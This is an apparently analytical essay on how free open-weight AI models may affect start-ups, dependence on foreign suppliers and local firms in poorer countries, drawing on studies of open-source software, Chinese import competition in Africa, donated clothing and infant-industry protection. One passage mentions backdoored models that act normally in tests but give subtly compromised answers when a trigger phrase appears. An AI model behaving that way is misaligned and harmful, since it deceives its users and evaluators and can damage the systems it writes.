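There are no long-run studies yet of how open-weight models affect start-ups. The nearest precedent is open-source software, which has been free to use everywhere for decades. Nagle and Greenstein (2020) compared how much each country's residents contribute to projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with how many technology companies are started there. They estimated that a 1% rise in a country's GitHub commits (individual code contributions) increases the number of new technology ventures by 0.1–0.5%, the number of financing deals by 0.6% and the total value of those deals by 0.97%.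 In a country where people start 1,000 technology companies a year, 10% more commits would mean roughly 10 to 50 more companies.

A simple correlation wouldn't show that GitHub activity leads to new companies, because a country with a growing software industry will have more of both. The researchers used instrumental variables instead. An instrument here is something that can affect company formation only by changing how much people contribute to GitHub. If company formation moves with the part of GitHub activity that the instrument explains, the activity is a likely cause. The method depends on the assumption that the instrument has no other route to affect company formation, which the data alone can't prove.

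The published version of the study is more cautious. Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) write in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* that they "cannot reject a causal interpretation", and they find the effect on new ventures in the following year. They conclude that open-source software complements what a country already has rather than replacing it, and that a country needs skilled people to benefit. For AI, this suggests that free models will help Kenya and Vietnam sooner than countries with few programmers.

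France offers a more direct test of policy. In September 2012 its prime minister told government departments to favour open-source software in their purchases. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared France with 20 other countries before and after the order. French residents made nearly 600,000 more open-source contributions a year, the number of IT start-ups grew by an extra 9–18% a year, and IT employment by 6.6–14%. Italy passed a similar law at almost the same time but never enforced it, and contributions there did not rise in the same way, which makes a general European trend an unlikely explanation. Other changes specific to France, such as the national campaign to promote start-ups that began in 2013, could also have contributed. The French state was also a large customer that could pay to install and support the software,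 unlike many governments in poorer countries.

All three papers measure contributions to open-source software or a policy that raised them, while the input argument is about using it. Follow-up work to the GitHub studies examined this difference by matching GitHub accounts to venture-backed software firms around the world. Firms that contributed to open-source projects grew more. The researchers traced this to contributors' ability to steer projects towards their own commercial needs, show investors and possible buyers what they can do, and win clients. They did not find that the growth came from cheaper software production or from learning about new software.

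This qualifies the case for merely using free models. Competitors can download the same software or model, so cheaper production may bring no particular growth. The three advantages of contributing are also harder to get from an open-weight model than from a project like Linux. A programmer in Accra can submit an improvement to Linux and see it adopted, but nobody outside Alibaba can do that with Qwen, because the company trains it in-house and publishes the finished weights.

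The finding has limits. Venture-backed firms can usually afford software, so a saving that matters little to them could decide whether someone like Simons starts a company. Models may also account for a larger share of an app's costs than databases and operating systems did. But the finding does suggest which uses of free models are worth most to a country. A team that publishes a fine-tuned model or a dataset for its language has something to show investors and clients. It can also contribute code to the free software that runs other people's models, or work with OLMo, the more open model that Nogueira recommends to Brazilian teams.

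## The case that adoption creates dependence on foreign suppliers

JibuDocs, the Kenyan company that digitises legal records, exists because a Chinese developer gave a model away. People who worry about dependence can accept that thousands of similar firms will prosper and still object that people in Hangzhou or San Francisco decide which languages the next model handles, what it costs and whether Kenyans can have it. Since the 1940s, scholars have made versions of this argument about trade, factories, payment networks and data, and they disagree about where the harm lies.

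### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman argued that a country has power over its trading partners because it can stop trading with them. That power depends on how much each side would lose and how long it would need to find other buyers and sellers. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Hirschman saw Bulgaria's gains from the trade as the source of the problem, because those gains were what it stood to lose. He added that exporters who depend on such trade will press their own government to stay on good terms with the stronger country.

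The book "sank like a stone", according to the economist Barry Eichengreen, and has only recently come back into fashion. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested its predictions with modern trade data. They found that when one country gains the power to disrupt another's trade, the two governments negotiate more. They also found that governments expecting a dispute rearrange their trade to gain this power in advance. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that China has outsized influence of this kind, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. More negotiation is weaker evidence of power than concessions would be, but the results suggest that governments take the threat seriously.

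Hirschman's argument fits closed models well, since the supplier can cut off one country and go on serving the rest, but it fits open weights badly. A developer that publishes weights can't withhold them from Kenya alone, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on, so it could only stop publishing for everyone. Kotasthane and colleagues think China might get round this by varying access to its best models according to a country's diplomatic alignment. They expect no restrictions until developers abroad rely so heavily on Chinese cloud services that leaving would be costly, which is the condition Hirschman described.

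### Prosperity without control

Latin American dependency theorists, most famously the Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso and his Chilean colleague Enzo Faletto, described a kind of dependence that involves no threat. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, a 1972 article, Cardoso pointed out that foreign capital was going into factories rather than confining poor countries to mining and farming, as older theories of imperialism implied it would. Manufacturing's share of American direct investment in Mexico rose from 1% in 1929 to 68% in 1968. Companies such as Volkswagen and General Motors wanted to sell to Latin Americans, so they needed at least some Latin Americans to prosper. But the new factories' technology and machines still came from abroad, mainly from the United States. Cardoso concluded that dependency and development "are not contradictory terms".

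Cardoso and Faletto (1979), in *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, distinguish underdevelopment, which concerns how diversified an economy is, from dependence, which concerns the conditions on which it takes part in world production. Argentina and Brazil had begun to make capital goods, such as machinery, without gaining full control over their economic decisions. Cardoso and Faletto also stress that outside power works through groups inside a country. A software firm whose income depends on foreign models, for example, has good reason to oppose limits on them, even if those limits might help local model developers.

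Pretraining is the AI counterpart of the technology industry that Brazil lacked in Cardoso's account. By the same reasoning, a country could be expected to have thriving app makers but no say over the models they use. This forecast is plausible but hard to test, because both growth and stagnation are compatible with dependence. Researchers would have to identify a decision the country could not make, such as adding a language to a base model, and check whether local firms found another way to do it.

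Other writers compare this dependence to colonialism. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam warned that India could become a digital colony. Kwet (2019) argues in *Digital colonialism*, using South Africa as his case, that American multinationals control the software, hardware and network connections on which digital life depends. He says they use this control to extract rent and watch people, and that they help Western intelligence agencies watch people too. He proposes decentralised technology that its users control directly.

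Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, see the harm in the extraction of value from people's lives through data. They compare this to the colonial seizure of land, and they mean the comparison literally. Chinese companies do this as well as American ones, and they do it to people in rich countries too. Couldry and Mejias criticise Kwet for saying little about Chinese companies in Africa. They also report a warning by Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, that calling every unequal international relationship colonial turns formerly colonised countries into passive victims.

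Kwet, Couldry and Mejias would probably object to a free chatbot that collects its users' questions. They would be less likely to agree about a hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers. Patient data stays in the building, so Couldry and Mejias's main complaint does not apply. The hospital also gains some of the direct control that Kwet recommends, but it still runs the model on foreign chips.

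In a 2019 article on what they call weaponised interdependence, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman focus instead on the structure of global networks. They argue that many of these networks send most of their traffic through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. GeopolX's *Weaponized Interdependence* gives finance as the clearest example. Most international trade is in dollars, which flow through banks that the United States regulates, so Washington can exclude a country from much of the world's financial system. It can do this even to a country it hardly trades with, whereas Hirschman's Germany had power only over its own trading partners.

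The hubs that countries depend on in AI are chips and clouds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where anyone can rent computers. Only 39 countries had a region, and only 30 had one with the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models run on. China and the United States together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A published model is almost the opposite of a hub, since thousands of copies exist and nobody has to return to the original, but every copy still needs a chip.

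### What surrounds a free model

The fullest argument that free models lead to dependence comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) compares these models with the network equipment that Huawei sold to developing countries. Chinese state credit financed those sales, at prices that a Samsung executive told British lawmakers no profit-seeking company could match. The US government feared that China would spy through the equipment, but no case has been publicly confirmed. Sharma argues that the supplier's power came from customers no longer being able to do without it, as Ethiopia discovered with its Chinese-built phone network. With AI, by contrast, the model weights are free, but a country has to pay for what it needs to use them.

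The first of these is chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that stored its numbers in an unusual format, which the company said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its newest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Sharma thinks the aim is for users of Chinese models around the world to adopt Chinese chips too. So far the models do little to lock users into those chips, since engineers can adapt such a model to American chips in days. The United States can also influence which chips a country uses. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

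Adoption can then extend to cloud services. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. Alibaba's free Qwen models add to its cloud business's AI revenue, which helps justify about $17 billion a year of spending on infrastructure. Sharma acknowledges that Meta and other American companies also give models away for commercial reasons, but she sees a difference in who ultimately gains, because the Chinese money flows back into state-backed chips and data centres.

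Huawei has also promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. American companies run similar programmes, but Sharma argues that Huawei's graduates will know Huawei's products. A pledge is weak evidence of how many people finish or what they learn. Some AI skills also transfer easily, as they did when Sunflower's Ugandan developer switched from Qwen to Gemma, although it had to repeat the model training.

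Sharma thinks most of the dependence comes from needing new releases, because a country that has downloaded this year's model will want next year's, and only the developer can supply it. American releases are not a sure substitute. A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint lost faith in open weights after reading that OpenAI had deliberately kept its open-weight model below the frontier for safety reasons. If other developers do the same, firms that rely on free models will always be behind the frontier.

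Sharma treats this dependence as a future risk and calls it "shallow" today. She says a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is still a customer choosing among suppliers. The leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese base models, and African projects to build sovereign AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants. She would worry if developers stopped mixing base models, or if customised models, software tools and trained engineers accumulated around Chinese models faster than users could switch.

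Her comparison with telecoms also has a weakness on the point she considers most important. A phone company's new equipment has to work with its old equipment, which is a reason to go back to the same vendor. A new AI model from another developer can usually take the same questions and training data as the old one, so each release gives users a chance to switch developers as well as a reason to stay. The comparison is stronger for chips and data centres, which cost more and last longer than a model.

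### Downloaded weights as the safer import

However, *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), a July commentary in the Hindustan Times, argues that cheaper Chinese models may give India more sovereignty than American ones. It compares two Indian users. A ministry that builds its work on Claude or ChatGPT sends every query to a company under American jurisdiction, and its system breaks if Washington cuts off access. A financial firm that runs a Chinese open-weight model on GPUs in an Indian data centre keeps its data in India, and the developer has no connection through which to withdraw the model. The commentary likens the developer to the author of a textbook that someone is reading in another country.

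They accept that China may stop publishing its best models, perhaps within 18 months, just as it restricted gallium, germanium and rare-earth technology once these became strategically important. But a government cannot "unexport" weights that people already have, so restrictions would affect only later models. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that China's commerce ministry had since proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, exempting technology already public through open-source releases.

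Suppose that an AI system saves a bank $100,000 a month and that the bank needs three months to move it to another supplier. If the bank uses a closed model and loses access, it loses $300,000 in savings. If it runs downloaded weights and the developer stops releasing new ones, the old model keeps working, and the bank loses only the improvement it would have had, say $2,000 in the first month, $4,000 in the second and so on. That loss totals $12,000 after three months and takes 17 months to reach $300,000, or five months if models improve ten times as fast. In either case the bank has time to look for another model, so a threat to stop releasing weights gives the supplier much less power than a threat to switch off an API.

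The commentary is less convincing on security. Indian firms worry about Chinese "backdoors", and the commentators reply that the firms are applying a fear of Chinese hardware to a file of numbers. Yet they also mention research on models that behave normally in tests but give subtly compromised answers when triggered by a certain phrase or situation. They point out that closed models could have the same flaw, but hosting a model locally does not remove it, because the flaw is in the weights. A compromised model that writes a bank's software could do damage without sending any data abroad. KrASIA's *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite* reports a related worry about malware or trojans in unverified files that come with a model.

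Hosting may matter more for censorship. In an experiment the commentators ran through OpenRouter, Chinese models tended to give neutral answers when other companies hosted them, but gave censored ones on Chinese companies' servers. They suspect this will eventually make Beijing uncomfortable with exporting the weights.

Their case depends on having somewhere to run the model. India has commercial data centres with GPUs, but American firms design those chips and the US government can restrict their export. The commentators recommend staying on reasonably good terms with the United States and having several Indian hosting companies instead of a single national cloud. Countries without cloud regions that offer GPUs have less choice. Firms there can still buy their own servers, but low API prices make that harder to justify. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers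 open weights one of the most viable routes to sovereign AI for poorer countries. But he warns that if firms respond to falling prices by renting models through foreign APIs, their dependence shifts from hardware to platforms.

Part of the disagreement is about what sovereignty means. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) defines it as a resilient technology ecosystem and the freedom to choose technology in India's national interest, and treats building the whole stack at home as probably out of reach. The financial firm with Chinese weights does well by that standard because it can replace them with others, but it is still dependent by Cardoso and Faletto's standard because foreigners decide what each new model learns.

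### An index of digital dependence

Few people have tried to measure this kind of reliance across countries. In *Digital Autonomy?*, Mayer and Lu (2022) built a Digital Dependence Index for 23 countries from 23 indicators of hardware, software and intellectual property. The data cover trade, patent ownership, and the market shares of foreign devices and platforms, including operating systems, search engines and social media. Scores run from 0, for a country that supplies all its own digital technology, to 1, for a country that gets all of it from abroad. In 2019, every country in the index except South Korea, China and the United States scored above 0.75, which Mayer and Lu classify as "high vulnerability".

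| Country | Overall score, 2019 | Change since 2010 (points) | Foreign devices and platforms, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.92 | −2 | 0.98 |
| Indonesia | 0.88 | +5 | 0.95 |
| South Africa | 0.87 | −1 | 0.96 |
| India | 0.80 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Kenya | 0.80 | −6 | 0.90 |
| China | 0.58 | −12 | 0.58 |
| United States | 0.47 | −7 | 0.07 |

Kenya's overall score is the same as Japan's, although Japan has a large electronics industry and many more patents. The way trade is scored may explain some of this. Germany imported $103.7 billion of digital goods in 2019 and exported $73.2 billion. Dividing its imports by the sum of the two gives 0.59, the score Mayer and Lu report. By the same arithmetic, a country that imports $100 million of phones and exports none scores 1, even if a dozen suppliers compete to sell to it, while a country that assembles phones from foreign parts and exports them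 scores much lower. CASSIS, the University of Bonn centre behind the index, also fills gaps in the data with averages, which could pull countries with poor statistics towards the middle.

Kenya and South Africa are the only African countries in the index. Mayer and Lu chose mostly richer, more technologically advanced countries and assume that most others would score higher.

The scores also don't fully measure vulnerability in the sense Mayer and Lu take from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, which is the harm a country still suffers after it has changed its policies in response to a shock. The index records how much technology comes from abroad, but not how hard that technology would be to replace.

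Mayer and Lu's index has no indicator for AI and would be a poor guide to dependence on imported models. A free download has no price, so it adds nothing to the trade figures. If Mayer and Lu added AI models by market share, as they do for browsers, an Indian bank running Qwen on Indian servers would count as just as dependent as one that sends every query to OpenAI. To tell the two banks apart, the index would need to include the time and money each would spend replacing its supplier.

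## What import shocks did to local firms

Rishi Bal of BharatGen sees cheap foreign models as rivals to Indian products, while Nandan Nilekani sees them as tools for building Indian products. Economists have asked the same question about Chinese manufactured goods for two decades. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its factories sold far more to almost every country. *The Chinese are Here* (Darko, Vanino and Occhiali, 2021) reports that sub-Saharan Africa's imports of Chinese manufactures grew more than fiftyfold.

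Local firms did not control the timing of the import surge, so it is closer to an experiment than most changes in trade. Its effects ranged from new jobs in Ethiopia to factory closures in South Africa, and much of the difference seems to depend on what local firms made.

### Separating a supply shock from a local boom

Simply comparing imports with jobs can mislead. If Ethiopians build more houses, they buy more Chinese steel and more Ethiopian bricks. Brickmakers then hire workers as Chinese imports rise, although the imports did not create those jobs. If power cuts stop half of Ethiopia's shoe factories, people buy Chinese shoes instead, and the imports appear to have caused job losses that were due to the power cuts.

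Researchers therefore try to isolate the part of the increase that began in China. They usually do this by looking at China's exports to other countries, an approach that Autor, Dorn and Hanson made famous in 2013 with a study of American job losses. EconPol's *Gendered Labor Market Responses to Increased Import Competition* (2025) starts from China's sales to the rest of the world because Mexico's imports from China may rise when demand in Mexico changes. When Chinese factories get better at making shoes, they sell more shoes in Togo and Malawi as well as in Ethiopia. A boom in Addis Ababa does not make people in Togo buy Chinese shoes, so if sales rise in all these places together, the cause is probably in China.

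In *Chinese Imports and Industrialization in Africa*, Mavungu Ngoma (2023) applied the method to 22 Ethiopian manufacturing industries from 2002 to 2017. She measured Chinese imports in each industry as a multiple of the industry's domestic market in 1998, before the surge. Her instrument was the average of the same imports in 12 other African countries, all between half and twice as rich as Ethiopia.

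Her estimate follows from two comparisons. One extra unit of Chinese imports in the other countries was associated with 0.302 extra units in Ethiopia and 4.6% more jobs in the matching Ethiopian industry. If those 0.302 units raised employment by 4.6%, a full unit would raise it by 4.6 / 0.302, or about 15.2%.

The method fails if the other countries had booms like Ethiopia's at the same time. For example, African countries that built mobile networks in the same decade would all have bought Chinese electrical equipment for domestic reasons. To check, Mavungu Ngoma replaced the African countries with eight rich ones, whose booms are less likely to match Ethiopia's. The rich countries' imports predicted Ethiopia's too weakly to be useful. The combined imports of New Zealand, Spain and Iceland were a better predictor and gave similar but less precise estimates.

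### Gains from cheaper inputs

The 15.2% rise in employment is for a one-unit increase in Chinese imports, meaning that they grow by as much as the industry's whole domestic market in 1998. An increase of ten percentage points would add only about 1.5% to employment. But imports did grow on the larger scale, from less than 10% of the 1998 market in 2002 to 135% in 2016. The average industry had 7,783 workers, so one unit meant about 1,183 jobs.

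Mavungu Ngoma then divided the imports into finished goods, such as towels and blankets, and intermediate goods, such as unfinished fabric, conveyor belts and machinery. Intermediate goods made up 78.5% of what Ethiopia bought from China, compared with 51.3% for the United States. One more unit of intermediate goods raised an industry's employment by 19.7%, although another passage of the paper gives 9%. The estimate for finished goods was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In *Pursuit of African industrialisation*, a summary for the International Growth Centre, she calls that effect negative without qualification, which her data can't support.

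An imported conveyor belt could still compete with an Ethiopian one, so she also traced which industries use which imports. Textile mills use metal and rubber parts, for example, so she assigned them a share of the metal and rubber imports. Measured this way, one more unit raised employment by 14.1%. She used Kenya's table of which industries buy from which, because Ethiopia's lacked many of the links.

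Her most persuasive check compares firms that had at some point used imported inputs, about 70% of the total, with firms that never had. Only the first group added jobs, whereas a general boom should have helped both. Chinese imports made shortages of raw materials less common, which plausibly explains the gains. In 2001 Ethiopian factories had listed these shortages among the main reasons they ran below capacity. Productivity rose as well. A government that keeps out foreign inputs, as Brazil once did with computers, gives up gains of this kind.

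The benefits went mostly to firms with at least 50 workers. Small firms find it harder to deal with foreign suppliers, and Ethiopian importers of every size struggle to get foreign currency. The census used in the study leaves out workshops with fewer than ten workers.

Two other limits matter for AI. Mavungu Ngoma dropped 74 of her 352 industry-years because Ethiopia had no local production in them. Nobody in Ethiopia made computers, for instance, so imports could not destroy computer-making jobs. Her results therefore can't be used to test the claim that imports keep an industry from forming. They also concern jobs, and employment in textile mills could grow without Ethiopia ever learning to build a loom. Cardoso and Faletto described this kind of growth without control in Latin America.

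Darko and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 2,150 manufacturing firms in 24 African countries, surveyed between 2003 and 2018. They measured productivity as how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. An extra $1 million of Chinese inputs for a firm's industry in its city raised the firm's productivity by about 0.59%. Competition from Chinese goods had no significant effect on productivity.

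The study also uses a second instrument, which doesn't depend on trends in other countries' imports. The largest container ships grew from about 4,800 standard containers in the early 1990s to about 21,000 in 2016, and shipping lines moved their older, still large ships to minor routes such as Africa's. Those ships can dock only in deep water, so cities near deep ports received more Chinese goods for reasons unrelated to how well their factories were doing.

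But the surveys follow only firms that survived, so they would miss the harm if Chinese goods had closed the weakest third of a city's factories. Among the survivors, the least productive firms gained most from competition, and Darko and colleagues think this may be because even weaker firms had disappeared.

### Losses where local factories made the same goods

*Dancing with dragons* (Torreggiani and Andreoni, 2019) uses South African tax records to follow more than 16,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2010 to 2017, with China's share of other poorer countries' imports as the instrument for Chinese import competition. Where Chinese goods took more of the market, surviving firms' sales and employment grew more slowly, and firms that spent nothing on equipment, innovation or training were more likely to close. Such spending reduced the damage, but only 6% of firms spent anything on innovation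 and 10% on training.

Some of the losses reached firms that did not compete with China. When a South African manufacturer lost customers to Chinese goods, its local suppliers also sold less.

South Africa had a larger and older manufacturing sector than Ethiopia, and more of its factories made the goods China was selling. In 2017 China supplied 59% of South Africa's imported clothing and 66% of its imported televisions, radios and similar electronics. Mavungu Ngoma attributes the two countries' different results to this overlap, since Ethiopia bought mainly inputs from China. Her explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has run the same analysis on both countries, and the two studies cover different years and types of firm and use different measures.

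Other middle-income countries also had losses. In Mexico, small plants and minor product lines lost sales heavily while large plants and core products held up better, according to Torreggiani and Andreoni's account of a study by Iacovone and colleagues. Darko and colleagues, describing the same study, report that large plants also gained from cheaper Chinese inputs. In Chile, employment grew more slowly and more firms closed during the 1990s, with no sign that surviving firms moved to more advanced products.

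The widest study, *Chinese Manufacturing Import Penetration and Firm Performance* (Avenyo, Spinola and Tregenna, 2024), covers 59 countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure investment. It matches surveys of 7,761 firms from 2011 to 2020 with trade data. Firms in industries with more Chinese imports had slower growth in productivity and employment, but exporters among them sold a larger share of their output abroad. The harm to productivity was smaller for firms that innovated or licensed foreign technology. The effect on jobs was small. When imports rose by an amount equal to an industry's entire domestic sales, employment growth was about 0.2 percentage points lower.

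Avenyo and colleagues used no instrument, arguing that a single firm has little influence on its industry's imports, so the imports are more likely to affect the firm than the reverse. This argument doesn't solve the power-cut problem, because trouble that hits a whole industry raises its imports and slows all its firms at once. The study also counted inputs and finished goods together, so its average may combine gains for some firms with losses for others.

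### Why two studies of Ethiopia disagree

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Mavungu Ngoma comes from Ethiopia itself. Afesorgbor, Acquah and Ayele (2022), in *Chinese Import Competition and Gendered Labor Market Outcomes*, found that firms facing more Chinese competition employed fewer women, with the losses mainly in production jobs. Men's employment did not fall, but their wages did. In an article for The Conversation, *Chinese imports could undermine Ethiopian manufacturing leaving women workers worst off*, the same economists first write that jobs declined for both sexes and then that total male employment did not suffer. The 2022 paper supports only the second statement.

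*The Impact of Import Competition from China on Gendered Labor Outcomes*, a conference presentation by Afesorgbor, Agbenyega and Ayele (2019), shows the design most clearly.

| | Mavungu Ngoma | Afesorgbor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2002–2017 | 1997–2010 |
| What they compare | 22 broad industries | Individual firms, in narrow industries |
| Chinese imports counted | Inputs and finished goods, together and separately | All imports in the firm's own industry |
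| Imports measured against | The industry's market in 1998 | The industry's market in the same year |
| Outcome | All jobs | Women's and men's jobs and wages |
| Instrument | Chinese exports to 12 other African countries | None in the presentation |

The narrow industry definitions probably matter most. If all textiles count as one industry, Chinese cloth bought by a blanket maker is an import in the blanket maker's own industry. If cloth and blankets are separate industries, the imports in the blanket maker's industry are mostly Chinese blankets. Afesorgbor and colleagues were therefore measuring something closer to the effect of competition alone. Mavungu Ngoma's estimate for finished goods was also negative, though imprecise. In their article for The Conversation, Afesorgbor and colleagues also accept that imports consisting mainly of machinery and other inputs could help African manufacturing.

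The results could also differ because of the market size used to calculate China's share. Suppose an industry has $50 million of Chinese imports and $50 million of local production, so China's share is 50%. If power cuts then halve local production, China's share rises to 67% even though imports stay the same. Jobs fall at the same time, so Chinese competition appears to be the cause. Using the previous year's share, as Afesorgbor and colleagues did, helps only if the disruption lasts less than a year. Dividing imports by the size of the 1998 market avoids the problem.

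The two studies also cover different years. Mavungu Ngoma's estimate became smaller and less precise after she added data from 1996 to 2001, when Ethiopia bought little from China. Her industry totals also include jobs at newly opened firms, while the other study tracks changes within firms over time. Women in existing factories could therefore have lost work to Chinese goods even as employment in the industry as a whole grew.

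### Donated clothes and African garment factories

Ethiopian mills had to pay for their Chinese machines, so the closest case in trade to a free AI model is donated clothing. Charities in rich countries sell many of the old clothes they receive to exporters, and the clothes reach African markets at prices that cover little more than transport. Frazer (2008), in *Used-Clothing Donations and Apparel Production in Africa*, estimated that these imports explain roughly 40% of the fall in African clothing production between 1981 and 2000, and 50% of the fall in jobs.

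A country's used-clothing imports could depend on how its factories are doing, so Frazer, in an earlier draft titled *The Impact of Used-Clothing Imports on Apparel Production in Africa*, predicted imports from rich countries' total used-clothing exports and from geography, such as a country's distance from donor countries and whether it has a coast. He reasoned that most people who donated clothes did not know they went abroad, so trouble in African factories could not have prompted the donations.

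Frazer compared the used-clothing trade to food aid, which helps consumers but can ruin farmers. He did not estimate how much African shoppers gained, because household surveys did not separate used clothes from new ones. His figures therefore show a loss to producers, but not whether the countries were worse off overall.

Calabrese, Balchin and Mendez-Parra (2017), in *The phase-out of second-hand clothing imports*, set out the case against blaming used clothes for the factories' decline. They cite Brooks and Simon (2012), who argued that the factories declined as used clothing increased, but that nobody could establish a causal link. In Kenya, garment production and used-clothing imports both grew in the 2000s. This example is weaker than it looks because it comes after the period Frazer studied and because Kenya exports garments. In Frazer's theory, factories that can sell freely abroad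 do not shrink when used clothes fill the home market.

The stronger objection is that production also fell for other reasons. From the 1980s, economic reform programmes cut subsidies to African manufacturers and opened their markets, which let in cheap new clothes from Asia as well as used ones from Europe and America. Frazer's instrument is meant to separate the effect of used clothes from such changes, but even by his estimate, 60% of the fall in production had other causes.

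Tanzania's clothing market shows that blocking a low-cost import might achieve little by itself. Calabrese and colleagues estimate that the country imports over 540 million pieces of used clothing and 177 million new ones a year, while its own factories make 20 million. If Tanzania stopped the used imports and its factories doubled their output, the extra clothes would replace less than 4% of the lost imports. Calabrese and colleagues think people might buy more new imports instead, and doubt that a garment industry would develop unless the country also dealt with the problems that already hold its factories back. By the same logic, if a country blocked DeepSeek, most of its users there would probably switch to ChatGPT.

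### Rivals and inputs in AI

These studies suggest, as a rough rule, that an import harms mainly the local firms that sell the same thing and benefits the firms that use it. In AI, developers that pretrain general-purpose models and companies that run general chatbots are in the position of the South African clothing factories. Sarvam and Maritaca compete directly with Qwen and free ChatGPT, and nothing in the Ethiopian results suggests that such firms gain.

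App makers are more like the Ethiopian textile mills. A cheaper model raises their value added, as the effective rate of protection implies, unless a free chatbot already does what their apps do. Companies that fine-tune models can both benefit from imported models and compete with them. Lesan could build its translation tools for Ethiopian languages on someone else's model, but the next free model may translate those languages well enough to replace Lesan's tools.

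The effect on computing providers depends on where firms run the imported model. A Kenyan hosting company such as EverseTech gains when local firms download Qwen and need somewhere to run it, and loses when they rent it from Alibaba's cloud. Suppliers to AI developers could also lose business, as suppliers did in South Africa. If Sarvam stopped training models, the companies that rent it chips or prepare its data would lose a customer, even if no foreign firm competed with them. Test laboratories and regulators mostly don't sell anything that a free model replaces, so studies of sales and jobs offer little guidance about them.

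A country with hundreds of app makers and one model developer would probably gain jobs overall, as Ethiopia did. People who worry about crowding out could accept this and still think losing the one developer matters more, because the country would lose its pretraining experience too.

The comparison with goods fails in several ways. Trade statisticians can separate towels from conveyor belts, but the same Qwen weights can run both a chatbot that competes with a local firm and an insurance system that a local firm sells. AI therefore has no equivalent figure to Ethiopia's 78.5%.

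Copying a model also costs almost nothing, which could spread the gains more widely than in Ethiopia. A three-person start-up can download weights without a shipping agent or foreign currency, although it still needs chips and skilled people. But easy copying also means that local model developers can't avoid the competition by exporting. An African garment factory that lost its home market to used clothes could try to sell new ones in Europe, where people pay for them, while a model developer in Nairobi would face the same free weights in Paris.

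A factory can do little with donated shirts except compete with them, but an AI developer can build on a rival's model. Maritaca, for example, can take a rival's weights and continue their pretraining on Portuguese text. A developer that does this keeps its engineers and some of their experience, though it gets less practice at pretraining from scratch. In the Belt and Road study, licensing foreign technology was associated with smaller losses, but firms that can afford a licence may be stronger to begin with.

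Economists who want to repeat the trade studies for AI will need a different method, because free downloads don't appear in customs records. Their task is easier in that they need no instrument to rule out local demand as the cause of the shock, since demand in Nairobi did not lead DeepSeek to release R1. But R1 reached almost every country at once, leaving few unaffected countries for comparison, so they would have to compare firms within a country, such as Kenyan start-ups that sold general chatbots before R1 and those that sold software for processing insurance claims.

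### AI as imported capital

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) studies the effect of cheaper AI in a simulated economy modelled on Latin America, where around half of workers are informal, meaning that they work outside the taxes and legal protections of formal jobs. In the model, formal firms use machines, formal workers and imported AI, while informal workers produce things with their labour alone. People can move freely between the two sectors. The paper simulates a 1% cut in the world price of AI.

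The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with AI when AI gets cheaper. If an insurer in Lima uses AI to help its clerks handle more claims, it might cut its prices, win customers and hire more clerks. In the simulation, cheaper AI of this kind raises formal employment, wages and investment. If the insurer can instead use AI in place of clerks, cheaper AI reduces its demand for them, and some end up in informal work such as street trading.

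The good news from Ethiopia may not carry over to AI. A new loom usually needs someone to run it, so cheaper looms can create weaving jobs, but an AI system may not need a clerk. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could make 8–14% of jobs in the region more productive and put 2–5% at serious risk of automation. Models have improved a great deal since then.

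The simulation covers workers in firms that use AI, and all of that AI is imported, so a price cut can't take customers from a local developer. To include companies like Maritaca, Montes-Rojas and colleagues would have to add a domestic AI industry and decide how easily its customers would switch to imports.

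## What protection did for young industries

South African clothing makers lost sales to Chinese goods, and Maritaca and Sarvam could lose customers to free models in the same way. That alone doesn't justify government protection, which costs an industry's customers money now in exchange for a benefit that may never arrive. Economists have had a test for whether that tradeoff is worthwhile since the nineteenth century.

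### The Mill-Bastable test

The test has two conditions. John Stuart Mill's condition is that the protected industry must eventually compete without help. Charles Bastable added that the later gains must exceed the early losses, after discounting both for time. Let *C*ₜ be the local industry's cost per unit in year *t*, *P*ₜ the price of the import, *Q*ₜ the quantity the country buys and *r* the interest rate. If protection ends in year *T*, it passes when

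*C*ₜ ≤ *P*ₜ in every year from *T* onwards, and

Σ (from year *T*) (*P*ₜ − *C*ₜ) × *Q*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ > Σ (before year *T*) (*C*ₜ − *P*ₜ) × *Q*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

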